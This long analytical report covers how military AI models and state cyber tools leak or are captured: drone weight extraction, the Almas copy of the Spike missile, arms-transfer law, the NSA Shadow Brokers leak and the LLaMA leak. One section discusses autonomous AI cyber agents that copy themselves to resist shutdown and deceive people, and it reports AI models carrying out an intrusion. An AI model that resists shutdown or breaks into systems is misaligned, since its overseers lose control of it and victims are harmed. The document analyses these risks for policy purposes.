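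A better-protected device can still leak information through physical signals. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that simple processors emitted while running them. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues later extended this kind of attack to Nvidia Jetson computers, the product family that Ukraine keeps finding in Russian drones. These attacks need a working device, specialised equipment and considerable expertise. A state laboratory could have the equipment and expertise, but the attacks would not work on a burnt circuit board.

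Designers could run the whole model inside a protected part of the processor, but this can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang et al., 2024). With a 50-fold slowdown, a drone that normally checks 30 pictures a second would check one every 1.7 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would fly about 46 metres between pictures, too far to follow a moving truck reliably. Other researchers have suggested protecting only the most sensitive part of the model, but Zhang and colleagues tested existing designs that do this and found that attackers could still steal valuable information from them.

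These experiments make Kuzyakin's claim harder to dismiss, because a well-equipped laboratory with a working Hornet would have several ways to try to extract its weights. But none of the experiments involved the Hornet, and none shows that Russia has its weights.

### Iran and the RQ-170

Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 shows how long a state may need to turn a captured aircraft into one of its own. The drone, a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft made by Lockheed Martin, came down largely intact in Iran in December 2011. Iran said its forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

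Iranian officials soon claimed to have read the drone's data. In 2012 they cited details of its maintenance history, and in February 2013 Iranian television broadcast footage that officials said came from its memory. In May 2014, about two and a half years after the capture, Iran displayed what it called a copy. In February 2018, more than six years after the capture, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli officials said the drone was modelled on the RQ-170.

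Iran had a state aerospace industry to do this work, yet the clearest result was an aircraft of similar shape. No public evidence shows that its copies match the original's stealth, sensors or software. The Hornet's airframe is much simpler, so Russia could probably copy it sooner. Extracting the drone's recognition model could take months or prove impossible, but if the model is stored as a readable file, copying it would take almost no time.

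Russia, Ukraine and Iran all had state agencies or well-equipped companies to examine what they captured, so encryption that only delayed their engineers might still keep a militia from reading the data. But a militia with ordinary equipment and a single engineer who knows Jetson modules might be able to read an unencrypted one like that in Zaporizhzhia.

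## Hezbollah's copied missile and the ways armed groups obtain advanced weapons

Few armed groups could take apart a captured weapon the way a state laboratory can, but some have a state to do it for them. In the best-known example, Israeli officials say that fighters from Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, captured Israeli Spike anti-tank missiles during the 2006 war and sent them to Iran. Iranian engineers copied them as the Almas ("diamond"), and Hezbollah later fired the copies at Israel.

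### From Spike to Almas

The Spike, a missile made by the Israeli company Rafael, has a camera in its nose. In most versions, a fibre-optic cable unspools behind the missile and carries the picture back to the operator. As The War Zone's *Iranian Knock-Off Of Israel's Spike Missile Used In Hezbollah Attack* explains, the operator can launch the missile at something out of sight, then find the exact target or switch to another during the flight.

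Most of what the public knows about the copying comes from a New York Times report of November 2024, which Deccan Herald reprinted. Its main sources are unnamed Israeli defence officials, who know more than outsiders but also have an interest in drawing attention to Iran's role. The evidence is better for some steps in the copying than for others.

| Step | Public evidence | Did it need a state? |
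|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah captures a launcher and several missiles, 2006 | Two Israeli officials, citing a stock check after the war; a news headline from that November | No |
| Hezbollah sends them to Iran | Israeli and Western officials and weapons experts | Yes, to receive them |
| Iran copies the Spike | The Almas itself, which appeared in public in 2020 and flew in an Iranian exercise in 2021 | Yes |
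| Iran supplies Hezbollah | Hezbollah's videos, and missiles that Israeli troops found in Lebanon | Yes |
| Hezbollah fires the copies | Hezbollah's videos from January 2024 onwards | Not once it had the missiles and could use them |
| Hezbollah makes its own in Lebanon | Israeli officials only | Yes, at least for the design |

The DefenceTalk headline *Hizbollah Seized Israeli-Designed Missile Launcher* (2006) appeared 14 years before the first public sighting of the Almas, so nobody invented the story of the capture afterwards to explain the copy.

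The evidence is weakest for the missile's journey to Iran. The officials produced no document or photograph of it, and Rafael has sold the Spike to dozens of countries, so Iran could in principle have got one elsewhere. But the officials' version is the most likely one, because Iran was Hezbollah's main supplier and had copied other foreign weapons, and the Almas works in much the same way as the Spike.

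The supply of finished missiles to Hezbollah is much better established. Ynet's *Hezbollah's 'diamond'* describes a launcher, shown in one of the group's videos, whose markings date it to 2023, so Iran was still sending new equipment shortly before Hezbollah used it. Israeli intelligence officials say that Hezbollah had earlier fired a few Almas missiles in Syria's civil war, but researchers at Janes, a defence intelligence firm, trace the first reports of combat use to early 2024, when Hezbollah attacked an Israeli naval base at Rosh Hanikra.

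Hezbollah's videos are propaganda and can exaggerate the results. One shows a missile, very likely an Almas, hitting an Iron Dome air defence launcher. The War Zone's *Whether Hezbollah Hit An Iron Dome Launcher Or Not* points out that the launcher seemed to lack several components and that no interceptors exploded inside it, so it may not have been in service. But Alma Research, an Israeli centre that studies the country's northern border, says the missile caused casualties in 2024. The monitoring service METIS relayed an unverified report that Hezbollah fired one at an Israeli tank as recently as March 2026.

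Copying the Spike took a missile industry. Ramati and Lappin, in *A Profile of Hezbollah's Almas Missile*, credit Iran's network of local suppliers, which make subsystems for the companies that assemble its missiles. Iran also kept improving the design. The first version had a range of about 4 kilometres and the third up to 16. A fourth, which Hezbollah apparently used in June 2024, replaced the fibre-optic cable with a radio link and sent back a sharper picture, according to Alma Research's *Has Hezbollah put the 4th generation of the Almas missile into operational use?*

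It is less clear what Iran learned from the Spike's software. Ramati and Lappin doubted that the Almas could recognise targets by itself. They described its seeker as working day and night, but Alma Research knew of no recording of a night launch and questioned whether the missile had an infrared seeker. Engineers who understood the hardware could also have written their own program to track a target picked by the operator. The Almas is good evidence that a sponsor can copy a captured machine for an armed group, but much weaker evidence that it can extract a trained model.

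If a sponsor did extract a model from a captured drone, the later steps would be far easier. Iran had to build Almas missiles and smuggle them to Hezbollah in Lebanon, reportedly through Iraq and Syria. A sponsor could send a model file over the internet, and the group could run it on computers it had bought. The group would still need weeks of engineering to fit the model to its own drones, unless the sponsor did that too.

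### Kwik's four routes

In *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2022), Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, asks more generally how armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons. He found very little research on the question, so he worked from studies of how rebels get conventional arms, and he describes most of his findings as "informed hypotheses". He left out simple home-made drones and considered only systems that take some investment and production capacity, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

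Kwik identified four main ways armed groups obtain advanced weapons: getting them from a state sponsor, buying them, looting them and developing them themselves. He ranked sponsors first because they can pay for the weapon, deliver it and teach the group to use it. Private sympathisers are a poor substitute. Non-state backers supported 35 of 111 rebel groups active between 1946 and 2004, but such backers mostly provide money, political help or shelter.

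A group that buys its own weapons needs a dealer and a lot of money. Kwik gave the example of the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition that he priced at about $40 million each. He thought many groups would keep buying rifles instead. He did not expect transport to be the main obstacle, since drones and small launchers can cross a friendly border as easily as other arms.

Looting has given many rebellions their first weapons. Fighters raid badly guarded police stations and bases, or bribe officials to divert arms meant for the army. But they can take only what the government has, and the states that rebels can rob tend to be too poor to own autonomous weapons. Such weapons are most likely to belong to strong states, which guard their depots and control their officers. Despite this problem, Kwik considered looting the only feasible alternative to a sponsor.

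Kwik thought armed groups were unlikely to develop autonomous weapons themselves. Armed groups do make weapons. Almost 20 percent of the guns that non-state groups carried in Nigeria in 2009 were locally made, and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines reportedly once had a factory with 100 employees that made rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. But an autonomous weapon also needs AI programming, which Kwik assumed would be beyond them.

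However a group obtains a weapon, it may not know how to use it. The Sudan People's Liberation Army bought and looted heavy weapons but used them badly because it lacked training and maintenance. Kwik expected AI to make this problem worse. A model that tells military from civilian vehicles might work only outside cities, or only in dry weather, and fighters who are short of weapons will be tempted to use it in other conditions. They may not realise that those conditions differ from the ones the model was trained on, since even specialists often cannot explain a model's decisions.

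### How the ranking has aged

The Harop's price is open to question. The article Kwik cites for it, the Jerusalem Post's *India to buy 15 Harop suicide drones from Israel*, also says that India bought ten in 2009 for about $100 million, or about $10 million each. Defense Mirror's *India Approves Purchase Of 54 Israeli Harop Drones* puts India's existing stock at around 110, which is hard to reconcile with either figure unless India made other large purchases.

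Whatever the Harop cost, Ukrainian companies now sell far cheaper drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias, then about $450, for a drone with a built-in AI guidance module. If a Harop costs $10 million, a buyer could get about 22,000 of these drones for the same money. The small drone has a much shorter range and a smaller warhead, and it is less autonomous because a person still picks every target (DroneXL, 2026). But a militia that wants to hit a particular army truck a few kilometres away doesn't need a Harop. Even the Hornet, which flies much farther than the small drone, costs $12,000 at most.

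These drones go to the Ukrainian armed forces, so an armed group would need a corrupt soldier or dealer to get one. RBC-Ukraine reports that the guidance module works only with Ukrainian systems and that Russia cannot use captured modules on its own drones. If so, this restriction offers less protection against the theft of a complete drone, which already includes a Ukrainian system that works with the module, than against the theft of a module alone.

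Low prices also undermine Kwik's hope that arms controls would work better on autonomous weapons than on rifles. He expected most such weapons to be large enough for outsiders to notice when a state transferred them. But a guidance module that sells for around $70 fits in a coat pocket, and customs officers will not see a model sent as a file.

The Taliban's victory in Afghanistan in August 2021 complicates Kwik's paradox about looting, which assumes that a weak state will also be poorly armed. The Afghan government was weak and corrupt, but the United States had armed it generously. The Pentagon later told Congress that about $7 billion of the equipment it had given Afghan forces remained in the country, including more than 300,000 weapons and over 40,000 vehicles. Kwik concedes in a footnote that the Taliban's looting shows stronger governments are not always exempt, but his argument has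 a broader problem, because a rich ally can arm a weak state well. This had already happened in Iraq, where the Islamic State group captured about 2,300 American-made Humvees when the army abandoned Mosul in 2014.

There is no good evidence that the Taliban gained a working military AI system in this way. They took mostly rifles, trucks and ammunition. Their experience with aircraft also supports Kwik's point about know-how. American troops had disabled many aircraft at Kabul airport, and the Taliban relied on former government pilots and mechanics to get others flying. In September 2022, a captured Black Hawk helicopter crashed during training, killing three people. But the next client army to collapse may well own thousands of drones with AI models on board, and those drones are much easier to fly than a Black Hawk.

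An armed group that captures a targeting model may have to retrain it. An army trains its recognition software on the enemy's vehicles, so the captured model may be better at finding the group's own pickup trucks than the army's vehicles. This would matter less with a module that follows whatever the operator selects, because it can track an object without identifying which side it belongs to.

Self-development has changed most since 2022. Kwik was partly right by definition, because he excluded the home-made drones that armed groups are best able to build. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, built its own remote-controlled Shaheen attack drones and used them in that offensive. A similar group could now add automatic tracking by starting from public vision models and getting programming help from commercial AI. It would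 still need skilled people to make the software work on a small computer and test it in flight, and some attempts would fail.

Lack of know-how is therefore less of an obstacle to using these weapons than Kwik expected, at least for the simplest kind. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use autonomous drone functions in a day or less. But lack of know-how remains a serious obstacle for a group that wants to repair a system, retrain it or judge when it will fail.

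Kwik partly anticipated this. He wrote that autonomous weapons as cheap and available as commercial drones would make state support less necessary but would not change his conclusions. Those conclusions do hold for long-range missiles and large loitering munitions, and the Almas is a good example. But armed groups now seem more likely to buy or assemble a short-range drone that can follow a truck through jamming than to get one from a sponsor. The routes are also less distinct in practice than in his categories. Hezbollah looted the original Spike, relied on a sponsor for the copies, and then reportedly began to make them itself.

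### Armed groups and captured software

Neither Kwik nor the reporting on the Almas gives an example of an armed group extracting source code or weights from a captured military AI system. When Hezbollah had an advanced weapon to study, it apparently passed the work to Iran. The clearest known case of anyone reading an AI weapon's targeting software is the examination of the Molniya drone by Ukraine, which has a state's resources.

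A group may still have done it. Cheap weapons with on-board models have been common for only a couple of years, mostly on a front line between two states. A group that extracted the model from one would have good reason to keep quiet, since the owner could respond by changing the software.

In 2008 and 2009 American forces found laptops holding video from US Predator drones, which Iraqi militants had recorded with a $26 program designed for picking up satellite broadcasts. The militants could do this because the Pentagon had left the signal unencrypted, assuming that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. The comparison with capturing a drone's computer is imperfect, because the militants did not get into the aircraft's software or take control of it. But a developer who leaves a drone's computer unencrypted is making a similar assumption about what opponents can do.

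### International rules on transfers

The only international text that directly addresses terrorists and autonomous weapons is not binding. In 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups". The same principle mentions physical security and protection against hacking, so it covers the software as well as the weapon. However, a state can meet it by considering the risk and then developing or acquiring the weapon anyway.

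The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, binds the states that have joined it. Article 6 forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For exports that Article 6 does not forbid, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risk that someone could use the arms to commit serious violations of the laws of war or terrorist offences, and to consider ways to reduce that risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, the state must refuse the export.

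Kwik points out that Article 6 is limited because a supplier who expects a group to make mistakes with an unfamiliar weapon does not necessarily know that it will commit a war crime. Article 7 deals better with this uncertainty because it requires a judgement about risk.

Neither article deals well with software. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks to small arms, along with ammunition and some parts, but it has no category for software or technical data. It would cover a model inside a guided missile as part of the missile, but probably not a weights file sent by itself, unless a government treated the file as a component. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, lists military software, but its members apply the list through their own laws and decide each export for themselves.

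A larger weakness is that the most likely suppliers can stay outside the treaty. Neither Iran, which voted against it in 2013, nor Russia has joined.

Binding rules already applied to the Almas. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1701, which ended the 2006 war, requires states to prevent their nationals from supplying weapons, or technical training in how to make or use them, to groups in Lebanon without the Lebanese government's consent. Iran supplied Hezbollah anyway. Similarly, the United States rejected a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling that it had broken international law by arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Better wording would help with governments that intend to comply, but the problem with other governments is enforcement.

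### The gap in legal review

When states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 requires them to check whether it would be lawful to use. The review of an autonomous weapon should establish, among other things, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough for its intended use.

Kwik finds a gap where a state makes a weapon only to supply it to others. Some lawyers, including those of the International Committee of the Red Cross, think the state must review the weapon. Many others think the duty covers only weapons that a state plans to adopt for its own forces. On this second reading, a state that the weapon merely passes through would have no duty to review it. The law leaves the final check to the recipient. That makes sense when the recipient is another army with its own lawyers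 and test ranges, but an armed group will rarely have either. Even if the maker's review finds the weapon unlawful, Article 36 does not forbid the sale, as the official commentary on the protocol confirms.

Governments could close this gap fairly easily by agreeing to review every weapon they export, and the cost would be modest for a state that already tests its own weapons. However, Iran has signed but never ratified the protocol, and a group can retrain a model after delivery, so the system it uses may differ from the one reviewed.

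### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference in Geneva was a chance to agree on new rules for autonomous weapons. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

After talks that ran through the night, the conference agreed on Saturday 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the eventual rules could be binding or optional.

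Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one to negotiate an "instrument", whose legal status states would settle later. At around two in the morning the draft still called for "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he blames both countries for weakening the text earlier in the week. But by his account, Russia was the one that held out at the end.

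A binding treaty would have affected armed groups only indirectly, because they cannot join the CCW. Kwik's argument about looting suggests that it could still have helped, since rebels cannot capture autonomous weapons from a government that has given them up. That benefit depends on how the treaty defines autonomous weapons. A definition that covers only weapons that choose their own targets would leave out the $450 Ukrainian drone, the kind an armed group could most easily use.

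### Training the recipients

Kwik's most controversial remedy is for sponsors to train the groups they arm. Fighters who understand a weapon's limits are less likely to use it where it cannot distinguish a bus from an army truck. The law does not require suppliers to provide technical training, so he suggests appealing to suppliers' self-interest, because a group that understands its weapons will also fight better.

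That is an effective way to persuade a sponsor, but it should worry everyone else. If training halved the share of a group's attacks that killed civilians but enabled the group to carry out three times as many attacks, the number that killed civilians would rise by half. Nobody has measured these effects for autonomous weapons. But Kwik himself cites research that outside arms support can prolong a rebellion and make it deadlier, which should count against any plan that makes such support more useful.

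He also argues that if a weapon's software reliably followed the laws of war, it would apply them on the group's behalf, and the group would have less need for unlawful tactics. Other states might then have reason to encourage such transfers. This depends, he says, on solving all the other problems, including misuse through ignorance. That condition is very hard to meet, because someone who holds the weights can change what the model treats as a target.

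Whether training makes sense depends on the group. It is reasonable for a disciplined insurgent army that already has the weapons and wants foreign recognition, especially if the lessons focus on when not to fire. It is a bad idea for a group that deliberately attacks civilians, since training would only make its attacks more accurate. American law also makes it a crime to train a designated terrorist organisation, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for lessons in using international law to resolve disputes peacefully.

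Keeping the weapons away from such groups is a better place to start. States that arm a fragile ally could give it smaller stocks, keep the training code and data at home, and supply drones that stop working unless the ally renews a digital authorisation every few weeks. These renewals would give the supplier a kill switch, which the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. Some allies would refuse, and a lost connection could ground their drones during an attack. But a supplier that sends thousands of AI-guided drones to an ally as fragile as the Afghan army was should accept that risk, or else send weapons that would do little harm if captured.

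Destroying abandoned weapons is a last resort. After Assad fell, Israel bombed Syrian bases and said it had destroyed most of the old government's strategic weapons before anyone else could take them. But bombing would be little use against an AI model that an officer had already copied to his phone.

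## The theft of the NSA's hacking tools

The best-documented loss of a state's offensive software is the theft of hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools. Within a year, attackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. As with model weights, the leak could not be reversed because anyone could copy the published files.

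EternalBlue is an exploit, a program that breaks into computers through a flaw in other software, in this case Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it to gather foreign intelligence for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report, quotes a former employee describing its use as "like fishing with dynamite". In the early years, EternalBlue often crashed the computers it attacked, so NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Even then, some officials wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

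### From the leak to the attacks

The Shadow Brokers first released a free sample of the tools and offered to auction the rest. In January 2017 they listed more of the tools they held. Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploits in March, a month before the group published the exploit for anyone to download.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
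| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch, MS17-010 | 0 | Supported versions of Windows | |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | Anyone with an internet connection | |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | Over 300,000 computers in 150 countries | Billions of dollars, perhaps $4 billion |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | Worldwide, with no reliable count of machines | Up to $10 billion |

WannaCry locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom of $300 to $600. Hospitals in Britain had to turn patients away. The White House provided the numbers of machines and countries affected, as MPR News reported in *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

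NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital network, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. CyberScoop gives a worldwide estimate of up to $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of the higher figure comes from guesses about other victims' losses.

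The leak was only partly responsible for NotPetya's damage. The attackers got in through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, and their program also spread with stolen passwords, which let it reach computers that had the patch for EternalBlue. WannaCry relied much more heavily on that exploit.

### Who used the tools

The US government attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 it charged six Russian officers. Before either attack, criminals were already using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Within weeks of the April release, DoublePulsar, another leaked NSA tool that keeps a hidden way into a machine, had infected more than 200,000 computers.

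The espionage group Buckeye, which Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links to China, had some of the tools before the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and against a Belgian educational institution an hour later. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed its tool to copying by using it, much as an army that flies an AI-guided drone risks exposing the model on board. Buckeye also combined DoublePulsar with a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about, which takes considerable skill.

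There appears to be no documented case of a terrorist or insurgent group using the leaked tools. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, write that the tools spread to "criminal, extremist, and opportunistic actors", but name no extremist group. Small attacks may have escaped notice, and investigators often cannot tell who carried out an attack. Still, the tools were free, ran on ordinary computers and came in a form that novices could use, so armed groups that badly wanted to attack hospitals or power companies this way would have had the means.

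Terrorist and insurgent groups' apparent lack of interest in the stolen NSA tools is only partly reassuring about military AI. A group that didn't already use hacking would have had to adopt a new kind of attack to use EternalBlue, whereas a stolen targeting model would improve the drones that many groups already fly.

### How the tools got out

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained the files. In September 2016, investigators favoured the theory that an operative had mistakenly left tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and that Russian hackers had found them, according to Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), a Reuters story.

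Later releases made that explanation look incomplete. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a November 2017 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the Shadow Brokers also had presentations and other files that no hacker would have taken on an operation. The group had entire tool kits, which suggested that someone had walked out with a memory stick. After 15 months, officials still could not say whether the source was a Russian break-in, an insider or both.

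Some NSA insiders took tools home. Harold Martin, a contractor, filled his house, shed and car with classified material, including much of what the Shadow Brokers published. He was sentenced to nine years in prison, but Federal Times' *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* notes that prosecutors never linked him to the group. In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought the dates fitted Martin but the documents pointed to someone with a different sort of access. Russian hackers took tools from the home computer of another insider, an NSA developer.

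An audit from the month the leaks began covered seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had started in June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the agency had carried out two of the seven effectively and two partly. It had failed on the other three, which were meant to reduce the number of people with administrator-level access, reduce the number allowed to move data on removable media, and monitor what administrators did.

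The NSA no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count its administrators. Its list of people who could use removable media had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's theft, and after the agency made a new count, the number of these people rose for the next 12 months. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

None of this explains the theft, since the newest leaked files date from 2013 and whoever took them may have done so before most of the new measures existed. But the audit shows how slowly a wealthy and secretive agency fixed known weaknesses after a disaster. Two years later, according to The Daily Beast, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out plans to require more than one person for access to some equipment rooms.

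RAND's security levels for model weights rely on the same kinds of control, including limiting access to a few people and monitoring them closely. A military that adopts these levels on paper should expect the number of exceptions to grow. Auditors should therefore ask for a current list of everyone who can copy the weights, and treat the lack of one as a failure in itself.

### Stolen exploits and stolen weights

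A stolen exploit and a stolen model both let someone reuse work that a state paid for. An intruder who knows only that Windows has a flaw needs time and talent to turn it into a working attack. The Shadow Brokers published finished programs, along with FuzzBunch, the NSA's software for managing them. Others could then adapt these tools. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone modified a leaked exploit to work on newer Cisco software. Someone who steals a model can similarly adapt it by fine-tuning.

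Unlike models, exploits lose value as vendors fix the flaws they rely on. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) covers 12 of the exploits in the April release. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, one in 2008, and the other three worked only on products it no longer supported. After that, an attacker had to find computers whose owners had neglected their updates. WannaCry showed that many remained, but their number could only fall as owners updated or replaced them.

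No update can stop a stolen vision model from recognising a truck. Disguising the truck can, but each owner has to do that separately.

Stolen weights, however, are harder to use than stolen hacking tools. WannaCry needed almost no equipment because it ran on its victims' computers and used each one to find the next. A thief with a stolen model has to supply the hardware and do the engineering. Hundreds of megabytes of NSA tools could do damage around the world within a month. The same amount of data could hold a dozen or more drone models, but each would need hardware and engineering before it could be used in an attack.

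A general-purpose model also loses its advantage as developers publish better ones. If a stolen model is eight months ahead of the best one available for download, the thief's advantage lasts about eight months, minus the time it takes to get the model working. But the theft of a narrow military model could matter for years, because public models may never match one trained on thousands of hours of secret battlefield footage. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for these small models, which are also the hardest to guard.

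### Could someone rebuild an AI cyber agent from its weights?

Dubber and Lazar apply the lesson of the Shadow Brokers to what they call military AI cyber agents, fully autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyberattacks. They expect states to build them to threaten power, water and fuel supplies. An agent that copied itself across many networks could survive its owner's attempts to shut it down. They argue that someone could rebuild a leaked agent "from model weights alone", without the original system or infrastructure, so even a partial leak would be dangerous.

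That claim is hard to reconcile with their account of how an agent would work. They describe at least six modules, which would gather information, operate on networks, deceive people, find flaws, write malicious code and direct the others. Each would need its own models, tools and connecting software. They call integration the main remaining obstacle and say that the module directing the others did not yet exist in a reliable form. Someone who stole the weights of one model, or even of every model, would still have to build the connecting software.

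They also concede that spreading a large model over many hijacked computers could make it slower and harder to hide. They think a well-resourced state could solve these engineering problems in a few years. An armed group might avoid them by renting a few servers, but the agent would then lose the resilience that makes it alarming.

The NSA case supports a narrower version of this argument. The tools spread quickly because the Shadow Brokers released whole programs that worked as delivered. Buckeye, an experienced espionage group, seems to have had only some of the tools and never used FuzzBunch, yet it built a working attack. Similarly, if part of an AI agent leaked, capable states and the best criminal groups would probably rebuild it first. Militias would benefit later, if someone published a finished version.

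The gap between the two has narrowed since Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out a long intrusion largely on their own, so reliable planning is now less of an obstacle. A stolen model that writes software well can also help its new owner write the missing parts. "From model weights alone" is still an overstatement, but the weights and a competent programmer may soon be enough.

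Several of the paper's proposals would help even if it is wrong about the timing. States should not publish a rival's offensive tools to embarrass it, as Russia may have done here, and should not give such agents to proxy groups. Hospitals, water companies and power stations should keep manual controls and offline records. These backups would have helped the Pennsylvania hospitals in 2017, regardless of who wrote the attack.

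### Warning and repair after a loss

The NSA could not recall its tools, so it had to limit what other people could do with them, and it was slow to start. According to the Reuters sources, about three years before the leak the agency learned that an employee had exposed some tools, including exploits for Cisco and Fortinet equipment. It set its sensors to detect their use, found nothing on American or allied networks, and did not warn the manufacturers. The lack of detections was weak evidence of safety, because Buckeye attacked the Belgian institution with an NSA tool during this period, although the agency may not have been watching for that tool.

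After the first leak in August 2016, officials decided that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should alert the affected companies. The resulting patch, released the following March, protected those who installed it, but the people who most needed it did not know how urgent it was. Microsoft credited nobody for finding the flaws (Engadget, *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks*, 2017). The government issued an alert after the April leak (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017), but no senior official told the public that this patch was more urgent than usual.

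Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped WannaCry when he stumbled on a "kill switch" in its code, according to IELR Blog. Microsoft also released emergency patches for Windows XP and other old systems it had stopped supporting. The NSA had to rebuild much of its arsenal and cut back new operations while it did so.

The owner of stolen weights would have no single company to warn. If the weights belonged to a cyber agent, the closest equivalent to a patch would be for the owner to run its own copy against widely used software, report the flaws it finds, and get them fixed before the thief can exploit them. The owner would need to start as soon as it suspected a theft. If the weights belonged to a drone model, the owner could retrain its own version and tell its forces and allies which vehicles and disguises the stolen one recognises.

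An army should find it easier in one respect to warn others that a targeting model has been stolen, because it can go on using the model afterwards. The NSA hesitated to warn Microsoft partly because doing so would make its own tool useless, and its former deputy director Richard Ledgett called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". The army would still have to admit the loss, and the thief would learn that the theft had been noticed.

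## The LLaMA leak and the military use of public weights

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it had approved, whereas the NSA had never meant anyone outside the agency to have its tools. About a week later the LLaMA files were on a public file-sharing network. By 2024 Meta was publishing newer versions for almost anyone to download. That year Chinese military researchers described a tool they had built on a Llama model.

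### Why access by application failed

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta licensed it for noncommercial research and considered requests from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case. Successful applicants received the weights, so they could study and alter the model in ways not possible through a chat window.

On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan, one week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent needs no central server, because people downloading the file also share pieces of it with each other. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page, CyberScoop reports. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the leak as the first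 time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

Meta could check who its applicants were, but it could not control the file once they had it. One shared copy was enough to leak the model, even if almost all of the applicants kept their promise. RAND's example for SL3 allows 20 people to make copies of a model, whereas Meta said in July 2023 that it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. No vetting process could make a group anywhere near that size safe.

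The leaker reportedly left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta could have used to find out whose copy it was. Analytics India Magazine noted that several days later Meta seemed to have taken no action and the torrent still worked. Marking each copy may deter a researcher with a career to lose, but it does much less to deter someone who applied under a false name or stole an approved researcher's copy.

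Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests to websites, calling one posted copy an infringement of its copyright. The chief executive of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. None of this affected the torrent or the copies people already had. Even if everyone who had the file had agreed to delete it, Meta could not have checked that they did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the same problem for governments, which might be unable to prove to each other that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

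A government that shares a targeting model with a dozen contractors and allies under a strict licence relies on much the same arrangement, though it has fewer recipients and can vet them better.

### What people built on it

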